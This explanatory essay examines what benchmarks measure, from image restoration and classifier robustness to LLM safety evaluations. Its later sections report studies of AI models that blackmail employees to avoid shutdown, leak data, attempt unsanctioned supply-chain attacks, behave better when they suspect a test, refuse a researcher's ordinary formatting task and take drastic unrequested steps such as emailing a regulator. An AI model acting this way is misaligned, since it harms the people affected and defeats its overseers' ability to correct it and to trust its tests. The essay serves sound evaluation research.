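PSNR can also be low when a model has removed the rain. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) reports only 21.10 dB for Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro on a set of pictures with simulated rain, and attributes this mainly to the model's tendency to produce plausible content instead of the exact original pixels. The low score is partly deserved, because invented detail misleads anyone who needs to know what was behind the rain.

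### Types of damage in a network's features

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks*, began with CinCGAN, a network that enlarges and cleans pictures. It worked well on the mixture of noise, blur and other damage in its training data but left other kinds of damage almost untouched. By contrast, BM3D, a method that needs no training, smoothed every picture.

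The researchers suspected that restoration networks distinguish between types of damage, so they examined the features, the numbers a network computes between input and output. One of the networks, SRResNet, had been trained only on clean pictures shrunk by bicubic downsampling. They gave it 100 pictures in three versions: clean, blurred and noisy. For each picture, they reduced the features from a late layer to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then reduced those to two numbers with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, and plotted the result. The clean, blurred and noisy pictures formed separate clusters, even though all three groups showed the same scenes. In a network trained to name objects, the points clustered by object instead.

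To measure the separation, they used the Calinski–Harabasz index:

index = (S_between / S_within) × (N − K) / (K − 1)

S_between is the spread of the cluster centres around the overall centre, with each cluster weighted by its size. S_within is the spread of the points around their own cluster centres. N is the number of points and K the number of clusters, so for 300 points in three clusters the last factor is 297 / 2 = 148.5. SRResNet had an S_between of about 35,500 and an S_within of about 8,600, which gives an index of about 613. In a test that followed the network through training, the index rose from 0 to 592.

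Not every network separates damage like this. SRResNet normally adds an enlarged copy of the input to its output, so its layers only have to compute a correction. Without that connection, the index was 3.55. Liu and colleagues infer that the connection removes most of the scene from the features and leaves information about the damage.

Another network's index fell from 322 to 14 when its training data included blur and noise, and it restored blurred and noisy pictures better. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that weak separation could be a rough sign of good generalisation. That is doubtful as a general rule, because SRResNet without the connection also had a very low index despite training only on clean pictures.

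### Information that a network contains but may not use

The clusters show that the features contain information about the damage, but they don't prove that the network uses it. Noise changes almost every pixel, so the features of noisy and clean pictures will differ unless the network cancels the difference.

Even untrained networks contain some information about the type of damage. In *Universal Image Restoration Pre-training via Degradation Classification*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a simple classifier to identify the damage from the features of four restoration networks with random weights. It chose correctly among five types 52 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. After the networks had trained on three of the types, the classifier was right at least 94 per cent of the time. Training therefore adds a lot, but a classifier's success alone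 doesn't show that a network has learned anything. In the same paper, teaching networks to classify damage before they learned to repair it raised restoration scores by up to 2.55 dB on a task with ten types, so recognising damage is not a fault in itself.

Networks trained on language can contain information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained on the networks' features, could tell past from present in new sentences 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This was almost as accurate as with networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. *Understanding AI from the Inside*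 (2026), a review of methods for examining AI models, also warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read.

Better evidence comes from changing part of a network and seeing what it can no longer do. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, trained a network to enlarge clean pictures, then trained it further to handle blur and noise. They identified the 1 per cent of its filters (small grids of weights) that mattered most for removing blur, and reset them to their values before the further training. The network could no longer remove blur but still removed noise. When they instead reset the 1 per cent that mattered most for noise, it could no longer remove noise but still removed blur. Compared with resetting a random 1 per cent, these resets changed the output about 95 times as much for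 blurred pictures and 165 times as much for noisy ones.

This shows that the network used different filters for different damage. But Xie and colleagues tested only two fairly simple types of network, using one strength of blur and one of noise, both of which the networks had trained on. Their experiment doesn't explain why a network leaves unfamiliar damage in place.

### Real rain and harder kinds of damage

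The rain in Hu and colleagues' scored tests was also artificial. Both programs add bright streaks to dry pictures, so the scores show a failure to transfer from one simulator to another. Real rain could be harder, for instance because it often comes with mist. They show only example pictures for real photographs, and benchmarks of real rain have their own problems. The two separate scores also can't be calculated for an ordinary rainy photograph, because that requires knowing where the streaks are and what is behind them.

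Recent rain-removal networks still have trouble with unfamiliar rain. *Cross-Scenario Deraining Adaptation with Unpaired Data* (2026) describes a test of current networks trained on a single dataset, Rain200L. Most did markedly worse on other datasets, where they left streaks behind or removed too much.

Simulated streaks are the easiest kind of image damage to study because they leave the pixels between them unchanged. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so there is no undamaged area to score separately. Hu and colleagues therefore used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for their blur tests. They also tried a different remedy, starting with VQGAN, an image generator pretrained on a large collection of photographs that builds pictures from a fixed stock of learned pieces. They retrained only the part that reads the damaged input, so the output still had to come from that stock. After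 training on Gaussian blur, this model scored 29.48 dB on simulated motion blur, about 1 dB more than ordinary networks.

They tested the explanation on rain with a similar network that had no stock of pieces and was trained from scratch. It removed the kind of streaks it was trained on but not new ones. This supports the idea that knowledge of clean pictures helps with unfamiliar damage. But this network lacked both the stock and the earlier training on photographs, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

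## Correlations across many models

The eight deblurring networks' rankings on the GoPro and Köhler tests had a correlation of 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.9. With 200 unrelated networks, the interval for the same correlation would be only 0.33 to 0.55. A large collection of models also helps researchers spot unusual ones. If models that score 80 per cent on one test usually score about 68 per cent on another, and one of them scores 75 per cent instead, researchers can ask what its developers did differently.

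### 204 image classifiers

An image classifier names the main object in a picture. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many have tried to make classifiers robust, meaning that they stay accurate when the pictures change. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 existing classifiers under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020).

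The artificial changes included 38 corruptions of ImageNet pictures, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression. They also included adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to make a classifier fail. The natural changes came from unaltered pictures. ImageNetV2 is a new set of pictures collected to replicate the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two sets of video frames test whether a classifier recognises objects in video and whether its answer stays correct across neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified.

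A classifier that is better in general will tend to score higher on all these tests, even if its developers did nothing to make it robust. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

Here β is the accuracy on changed pictures expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. It was estimated by fitting a straight line to the accuracies of 78 models trained only on ImageNet's usual training set, without special measures for robustness. Each accuracy p was first converted to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent.

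In an example from Taori and colleagues, classifier A's accuracy falls from 80 per cent on the standard pictures to 75 per cent on the changed ones, and classifier B's falls from 90 to 76. Suppose ordinary models with standard accuracies of 80 and 90 per cent usually get 68 and 79 per cent on the changed pictures. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = 7 points, and B's is 76 − 79 = −3 points. A has higher effective robustness, but B is more accurate on both kinds of picture. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much a method raises a given model's accuracy on the changed pictures. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

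### Little transfer to newly collected pictures

For the ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. Every model lost accuracy on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. Most methods for improving robustness left models close to the same linear trend.

The next table shows the correlations between effective robustness to artificial changes and effective robustness to natural ones, across the models outside the ordinary group.

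| Natural change | Average of corruptions | Average of adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet video frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YouTube video frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Worst nearby frame, ImageNet video | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Worst nearby frame, YouTube video | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Taori and colleagues concluded that there is often little or no transfer. That fits the newly collected photographs, but the correlations for video are moderate to strong. The highest involve models trained to resist adversarial changes, which also gave steadier answers across neighbouring frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points on the two worst-frame tests. But this training made the models less accurate in general. Among versions of ResNet-50, it lowered worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on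 one set and 0.7 on the other, so a user would usually have been better off without it.

The artificial tests would have looked much more useful without the correction for ordinary accuracy. An earlier study reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to the correction and partly to their cleaner video data.

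Even the correlations that remain don't show that training on an artificial change will help with a natural one. A model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the test pictures had altered saturation, compared with 12 for a model without this training. On video, the first model lost 18 points and the second lost 19. Robustness to changes in brightness correlated at up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on such changes scored −0.28 points there, barely different from −0.36 for the same network without that training.

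The main exception to the lack of transfer was training on larger and more varied data. A network trained on 11,000 object categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. The collection's most accurate model, which scored 88.3 per cent on ImageNet, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where an ordinary model would have lost 8.6. Quantity alone doesn't explain these gains, because another network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer categories, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels matters, or that extra data helps only once a dataset is already large.

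### A test on real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of these conclusions. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and tested ten classifiers on them and on ImageNet pictures with four kinds of simulated blur. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. AugMix and DeepAugment are methods that distort the training pictures in varied ways.

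| Classifier | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With more training data | 59 | 54.8 |
| With self-attention, which links distant parts of a picture | 62 | 56.5 |
| With adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| With speckle noise in training | 62 | 56.9 |
| With training pictures in the style of artworks | 61 | 56.7 |
| With AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
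| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58 | 54.3 |

The two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Each change to ResNet-50 also moved the error in the same direction on both tests, but the size of the benefit differed. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, 7 points is a solid improvement, while the differences of less than a point between several middle entries mean little.

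Better accuracy on clean pictures can't explain the whole improvement. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a slightly higher error rate than plain ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet pictures (24.2 per cent against 23.9) but still did best on real blur. The versions trained with speckle noise and artworks also did worse than plain ResNet-50 on clean pictures and better on blurry ones. These results are evidence of transfer even by Taori and colleagues' stricter standard.

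Hendrycks and colleagues also found transfer to another natural change. On 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced ResNet-50's error from 63.9 to 53.2 per cent. But the improvement didn't carry over everywhere. When they trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America and tested them on photographs from France, the plain network's error rose from 27.2 to 56.7 per cent, and that of the network with AugMix from 26.6 to 55.4. Results were similarly disappointing for changes in how clothes appeared in photographs.

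Taori and colleagues then added the DeepAugment models to their own collection. When combined with AugMix, these models had an effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on the renditions, but DeepAugment gave no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two teams' measurements therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Performance on images with artificially damaged texture and fine detail can predict performance on real pictures that differ in those ways. It is much less useful for predicting performance on unfamiliar buildings or a new collection of ordinary photographs, and averaging over many natural changes hides this difference.

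Results from a classifier called CLIP later showed how much the pattern depended on which models researchers had included. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP learned from 400 million internet pictures with accompanying text, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. It scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, the same as a standard network, ResNet-101. On ImageNetV2 it scored 70.1 per cent to ResNet-101's 64.3, and on ObjectNet 72.3 to 32.6. Researchers could not have predicted the advantage of this different kind of training from a line fitted to models with the same training data. When they adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the naturally changed pictures fell slightly.

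### Hidden abilities behind language-model scores

With language models, researchers use large collections of scores to ask what the tests measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, started from the latent-factor model that psychologists use for intelligence and personality tests:

x = Lf + e

In the equation x = Lf + e, x lists one language model's scores on all the tests, and f lists its levels of a few hidden abilities, called factors. The table L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the error specific to each test. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.1 on vocabulary. A model that is 1 standard deviation above average in reasoning and 2 below in vocabulary should score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average on the test. Researchers know only the scores,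 so they use a computer to search for the loadings and factors that best reproduce the correlations among tests. If two mathematics tests load on the same factor and a history test doesn't, that is evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

Language models differ from people in that their size strongly affects almost every score. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A factor that looks like general intelligence may therefore mostly reflect size. To allow for this, Kearns made the hidden abilities depend on it:

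B = L[w log n] + E

B contains the scores of all the models, n contains their parameter counts, and w contains the effect of size on each ability. E contains the errors, including the part of each ability that size does not explain. Kearns also transformed the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100 per cent.

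The data covered 4,395 models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and 19 tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. With the standard latent-factor model, a single factor explained 72 per cent of the variation shared across the tests, and scores on that factor rose with model size. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. These factors roughly matched simple counting and parsing, reasoning and common sense, and multi-step tasks.

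Kearns concludes that the dominant factor stood in for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size split the variation in almost the same way, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent, which weakens the support for this conclusion. The curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, although the fit itself became slightly worse.

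Kearns also tested how well the method predicted scores on 19 tasks, none of which concerned safety. For each task, the method estimated models' abilities from the other 18, used the 80 per cent of models that scored lowest on the task to learn how those abilities related to its scores, and predicted the scores of the rest. The mean squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method based on principal components, the directions in which scores vary most, and 3.561 for model size alone. Kearns's method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, which could easily be chance, and a single task accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference in average error. A statistical test gave p = 0.637, far from significant. Hidden abilities clearly predict new test scores better than size does, but the case for estimating them this way is still weak.

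### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title *Safetywashing* for the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of results from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This component captured 70.8 per cent of the variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and scores on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher safety score always meant safer.

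| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
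| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, less strongly than ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may behave differently from tests of what a model tends to do, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

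The scoring formula can also determine the result. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Across language models, a direct measure of calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. The Brier score, another common measure, correlated at 0.96 because it also improves when a model is right more often.

A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But the correlation weakens a developer's claim that safety work raised the score, because greater capability could also explain it, just as better ordinary accuracy can explain a classifier's higher score on changed pictures. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. They describe the sycophancy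 test's correlation as low, but −0.67 is as strong as the average correlation between capability tests, in the opposite direction. More capable models flattered users more, so this score isn't independent of capability either.

Later results vary with what researchers measure. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability, judged by people comparing their answers, and their safety in areas such as cybersecurity. It concludes that making models more capable does not inherently make them safer.

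In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). After allowing for knowledge, Wang and colleagues detected no link between safety scores and task success, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

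The safety benchmarks also gave conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, it correctly judged only 4 per cent of the harmless records safe, the worst result of the 18. A model can do well on AgentHarm because it refuses harmful tasks or because it lacks the skill to finish them. R-Judge's main score can also mislead, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested.

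### Models that are not independent

Across Wang and colleagues' first seven models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model cleared, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result was also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39.

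Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so adding another one provides less new information than adding an unrelated model. On public leaderboards, many entries are modified copies of the same few models. Kearns describes an earlier study that began with 3,862 leaderboard models and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. Kearns's own 4,395 models came from a leaderboard with 64 architectures. If they formed 64 equal families and half of the variation in scores lay between families, they would estimate an average score only as precisely as about 126 independent models. Developers may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, which can distort the correlations further.

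Adding more independent models would make the correlations more precise, but wouldn't show that any of the tests predicts how models behave outside testing. The strongest correlation Wang and colleagues found after allowing for knowledge was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a test of whether models resist prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests that researchers wrote. The correlation is good evidence that they measure something in common, but a model that recognises such requests as tests could do well on both and still help a real criminal.

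## Safety scenarios in which realism is varied

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how language models behave when they work for invented companies. In its best-known scenario, a model pursues a goal for its employer, reads the company's email and can act without asking anyone. The emails reveal that the model is about to be shut down and that an employee who may stand in its way is having an affair with a colleague. The model can accept failure or threaten to expose the affair. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies and that the blackmail rate reached 96 per cent. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to someone's death.

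The researchers said they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025) and noted that real deployments usually offer more nuanced alternatives. The 96 per cent is therefore the highest rate at which a model used blackmail when it held compromising information, faced a threat and had no harmless way to succeed. Even for that narrow situation, the figure applies to real offices only if the model would treat a real employee the same way.

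### Runs that sort themselves

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search it for signs that the model suspects a test. Anthropic's team and others have compared runs in which a model said the situation was real with runs in which it said it was a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely on hazardous tasks in 24 per cent of the runs in which it suspected an evaluation and in 39 per cent of the others.

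We can't conclude from these runs that the suspicion made the model safer, because suspicion was not assigned at random. Whatever made the model suspicious in some runs may also have made it careful. In the invented example below, a model faces 100 obvious hazards and 100 subtle ones.

| Hazard | Unsafe runs when the model suspects a test | Unsafe runs when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
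| Subtle | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Both | 18 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

Suspicion has no effect on this model's behaviour. It acts unsafely in 10 per cent of runs with an obvious hazard and 50 per cent of runs with a subtle one, whether or not it suspects a test. Yet its overall rate of unsafe behaviour is 24 percentage points lower in runs where it suspects a test, because obvious hazards make it both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to act unsafely.

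Causation can also run the other way, since a model that is already going to refuse may mention a possible test as one more reason. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so some runs counted as unaware may belong in the aware group.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always act more cautiously, either. In one run that *SayDo* describes, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the substance, and poured it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should record what kind of test a model thinks it is in, because models that suspect a test of their capabilities tend to comply. A single rate of awareness would combine those runs with runs in which the model expects a test of its ethics.

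### Too low or too high

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave better than it would outside the test, so researchers underestimate misconduct. Simulation awareness, a model's recognition that its surroundings are not real, can have the opposite effect. A model may do things to a pretend victim that it wouldn't do to a real one, which leads researchers to overestimate misconduct.

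Both problems affect a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute built it after models attacked outsiders during one of its evaluations in July 2026. In one scenario, the model has to break into a computer on a practice network and read a file. Its instructions list the parts of the network it may attack. Notes from earlier work describe about twenty failed attempts, and the internet appears to be reachable. The researchers want to know whether the model will resort to a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in public software that the target uses. This would require deceiving people outside the exercise. Another AI model simulates the network, the websites and the people, so the attack harms nobody.

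*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 100 such scenarios for eight models. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and how often it said in its reasoning that the results from its software tools were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called its tool results fabricated |
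|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in these tests may overstate how often it would attack in real use, because it usually knew that nothing was real. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, think simulation awareness may explain some of its attacks but still find its behaviour concerning. Within a single run, it often described the same people as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had called probably real. It may also have used the simulation as an excuse. It once dismissed a string as fake because it counted 63 characters, when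 the string had the correct 64. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not anyone was real.

This doubt applies less to Mythos 5's rate, because the model seldom called its tool results fabricated and described the online services as real more often than as simulated.

The low attack rates may mislead in the other direction. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models behave better or are just better at recognising the test.

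A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model recognises a test in 400 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 5 per cent of them. In the other 600 runs, it misbehaves 30 per cent of the time. The measured rate is

(400 × 0.05 + 600 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 200 / 1,000 = 20 per cent

which is not the model's rate in either group. Now suppose that the next version recognises the test in 800 runs but otherwise behaves exactly as before. The measured rate falls to (40 + 60) / 1,000, or 10 per cent. Misconduct seems to have halved, although the new version is just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't recognise a test.

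With simulation awareness, the overall rate of misbehaviour can err the other way. A model could misbehave in 40 per cent of the runs in which it has concluded that nobody is real and in 10 per cent of the rest. If the two kinds of run were equally common, the overall rate would be 25 per cent, two and a half times the rate in the runs it took for real. Discarding the aware runs would not solve either problem, because the remaining runs are not a random sample and may include some in which the model was aware but did not say so.

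Evaluation awareness could also inflate misconduct, if a model acts out the behaviour it thinks researchers hope to find. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues for this explanation. In one experiment, the researchers strengthened the internal features of GPT-OSS-20b that they associated with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). This increased the model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features associated with scheming did. The experiment links sycophancy to evaluation awareness but does not measure how much misconduct is a performance.

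### Changing what a model believes

The simplest way to avoid self-sorted runs is to tell the model whether it is being evaluated and compare how it behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show a marker, a distinctive behaviour that helps researchers study when the model recognises an evaluation without saying so. The marker became more frequent when researchers added a line to the model's instructions telling it that it was being evaluated, and almost disappeared when they told it that it was not. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

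The researchers controlled the added line, so the line caused the change. But they had trained this model to show the marker, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for ordinary misconduct in an ordinary model. A written assurance may also fail to convince a model, or even make it suspicious, since real users rarely say that they are not running a test.

Activation steering doesn't require an assurance. Researchers compare a model's internal activations on test-like and ordinary text, find the direction in which they differ, and shift the activations along that direction while the model runs. Several teams, including Anthropic's, have found that steering changes safety-related behaviour. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that this doesn't prove that awareness caused the change,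 because steering may act on refusal directly.

To investigate, they adjusted individual neurons, the smallest units whose activity they could change. They gave harmful requests to four openly available models, QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. For each model, they found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then fixed each of the top 5,000 at its average activity in the rest of the reasoning. Before this change, the models mentioned a test in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, they did so in at most 1.4 per cent. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

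QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change, but reduced suspicion of a test can explain at most about half of that drop. Refusals fell even in runs in which the model never mentioned a test, and Feng and colleagues estimate that its written remarks about tests explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop. One of the neurons they had selected for its link with tests also promoted words such as "refuse" and "avoid". When they repeated the experiment but preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. The rest of the drop could reflect recognition that the model didn't put into words, or other functions of the same neurons.

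Written remarks are also a poor guide to a model's internal state. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured both in six open models. When a benchmark question was paired with a message from a real conversation, the internal signal at each model's best layer identified the benchmark question more than 70 per cent of the time. However, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no written sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal signal and the written signs was below 0.19 in every model, and in most models it was about what a random direction would give. Steering along the signal did, however, make four models mention tests more often, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

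The internal signal, too, may reflect more than awareness of being tested. The benchmark questions and the real messages differed in subject and style, so a signal that responds to those differences would separate them even in a model with no such awareness.

### Changing the scenario instead

Researchers can also keep the model unchanged and make the scenario more convincing, but it is hard to predict which details matter. *Propensity Inference* (2026) estimates how features of test environments affect unprompted evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. The researchers expected threats and conflicts between the model's goals and people's goals to matter a lot, because the models often discussed them at length, but they found effects of only 2:1 or less.

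*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) separates two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The model may notice that its environment is artificial, for example because a simulated tool gives odd results, or that its task is unusual. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. The tests ran on Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and software that another model interacts with. The team improved Petri by imitating the instructions and tools of Claude Code, a real programming assistant.

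To test the environment separately from the task, the researchers took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them in the simulation. They then showed the Claude models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. The early version of Opus 4.5 was correct 62 per cent of the time, while the other two models did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, at least for ordinary programming.

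It was less convincing when the task offered a chance for sabotage. All three models picked out those records more easily, often because the situations were so sensitive. Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 36.3 per cent when it reasoned first. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

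Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but the ones that people checked were false alarms. This is encouraging, but a model that sabotages research only when detection seems unlikely would have produced the same result. The researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task would matter less if real users set the same mix of tasks, because the model would be just as suspicious in real use. That is reasonable, but companies don't yet give models many tasks like these, so nobody can check whether the mix matches real use.

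Two of the models frequently refused in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 also refused during real work, when a researcher asked it to help format the descriptions of the test scenarios. It said that it did not want to assist with research involving deception. This single case shows that refusals also happen outside the simulation, but it can't confirm how often.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried an automatic way to make Petri's simulations more convincing. Before each step, the simulator drafts several versions. A copy of the model under test criticises them, the simulator revises them, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy a test record and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable,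 the test record would win half the time. The table gives its win rates across 149 scenarios and the direction of change in an automatic score for concerning behaviour.

| Model | Win rate, ordinary tests | Win rate, revised tests | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

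The revised tests were more realistic for every model but still far from the 50 per cent mark. The changes in behaviour are harder to interpret. Concerning behaviour decreased in GPT-5.5, although it should have increased in all four models if the added realism had simply stopped them from putting on good behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the decrease to the content of the scenarios. In the ordinary tests, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. The revised tests never combined these conditions. They also replaced blatantly harmful requests with harm hidden in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with the hidden harm more often.

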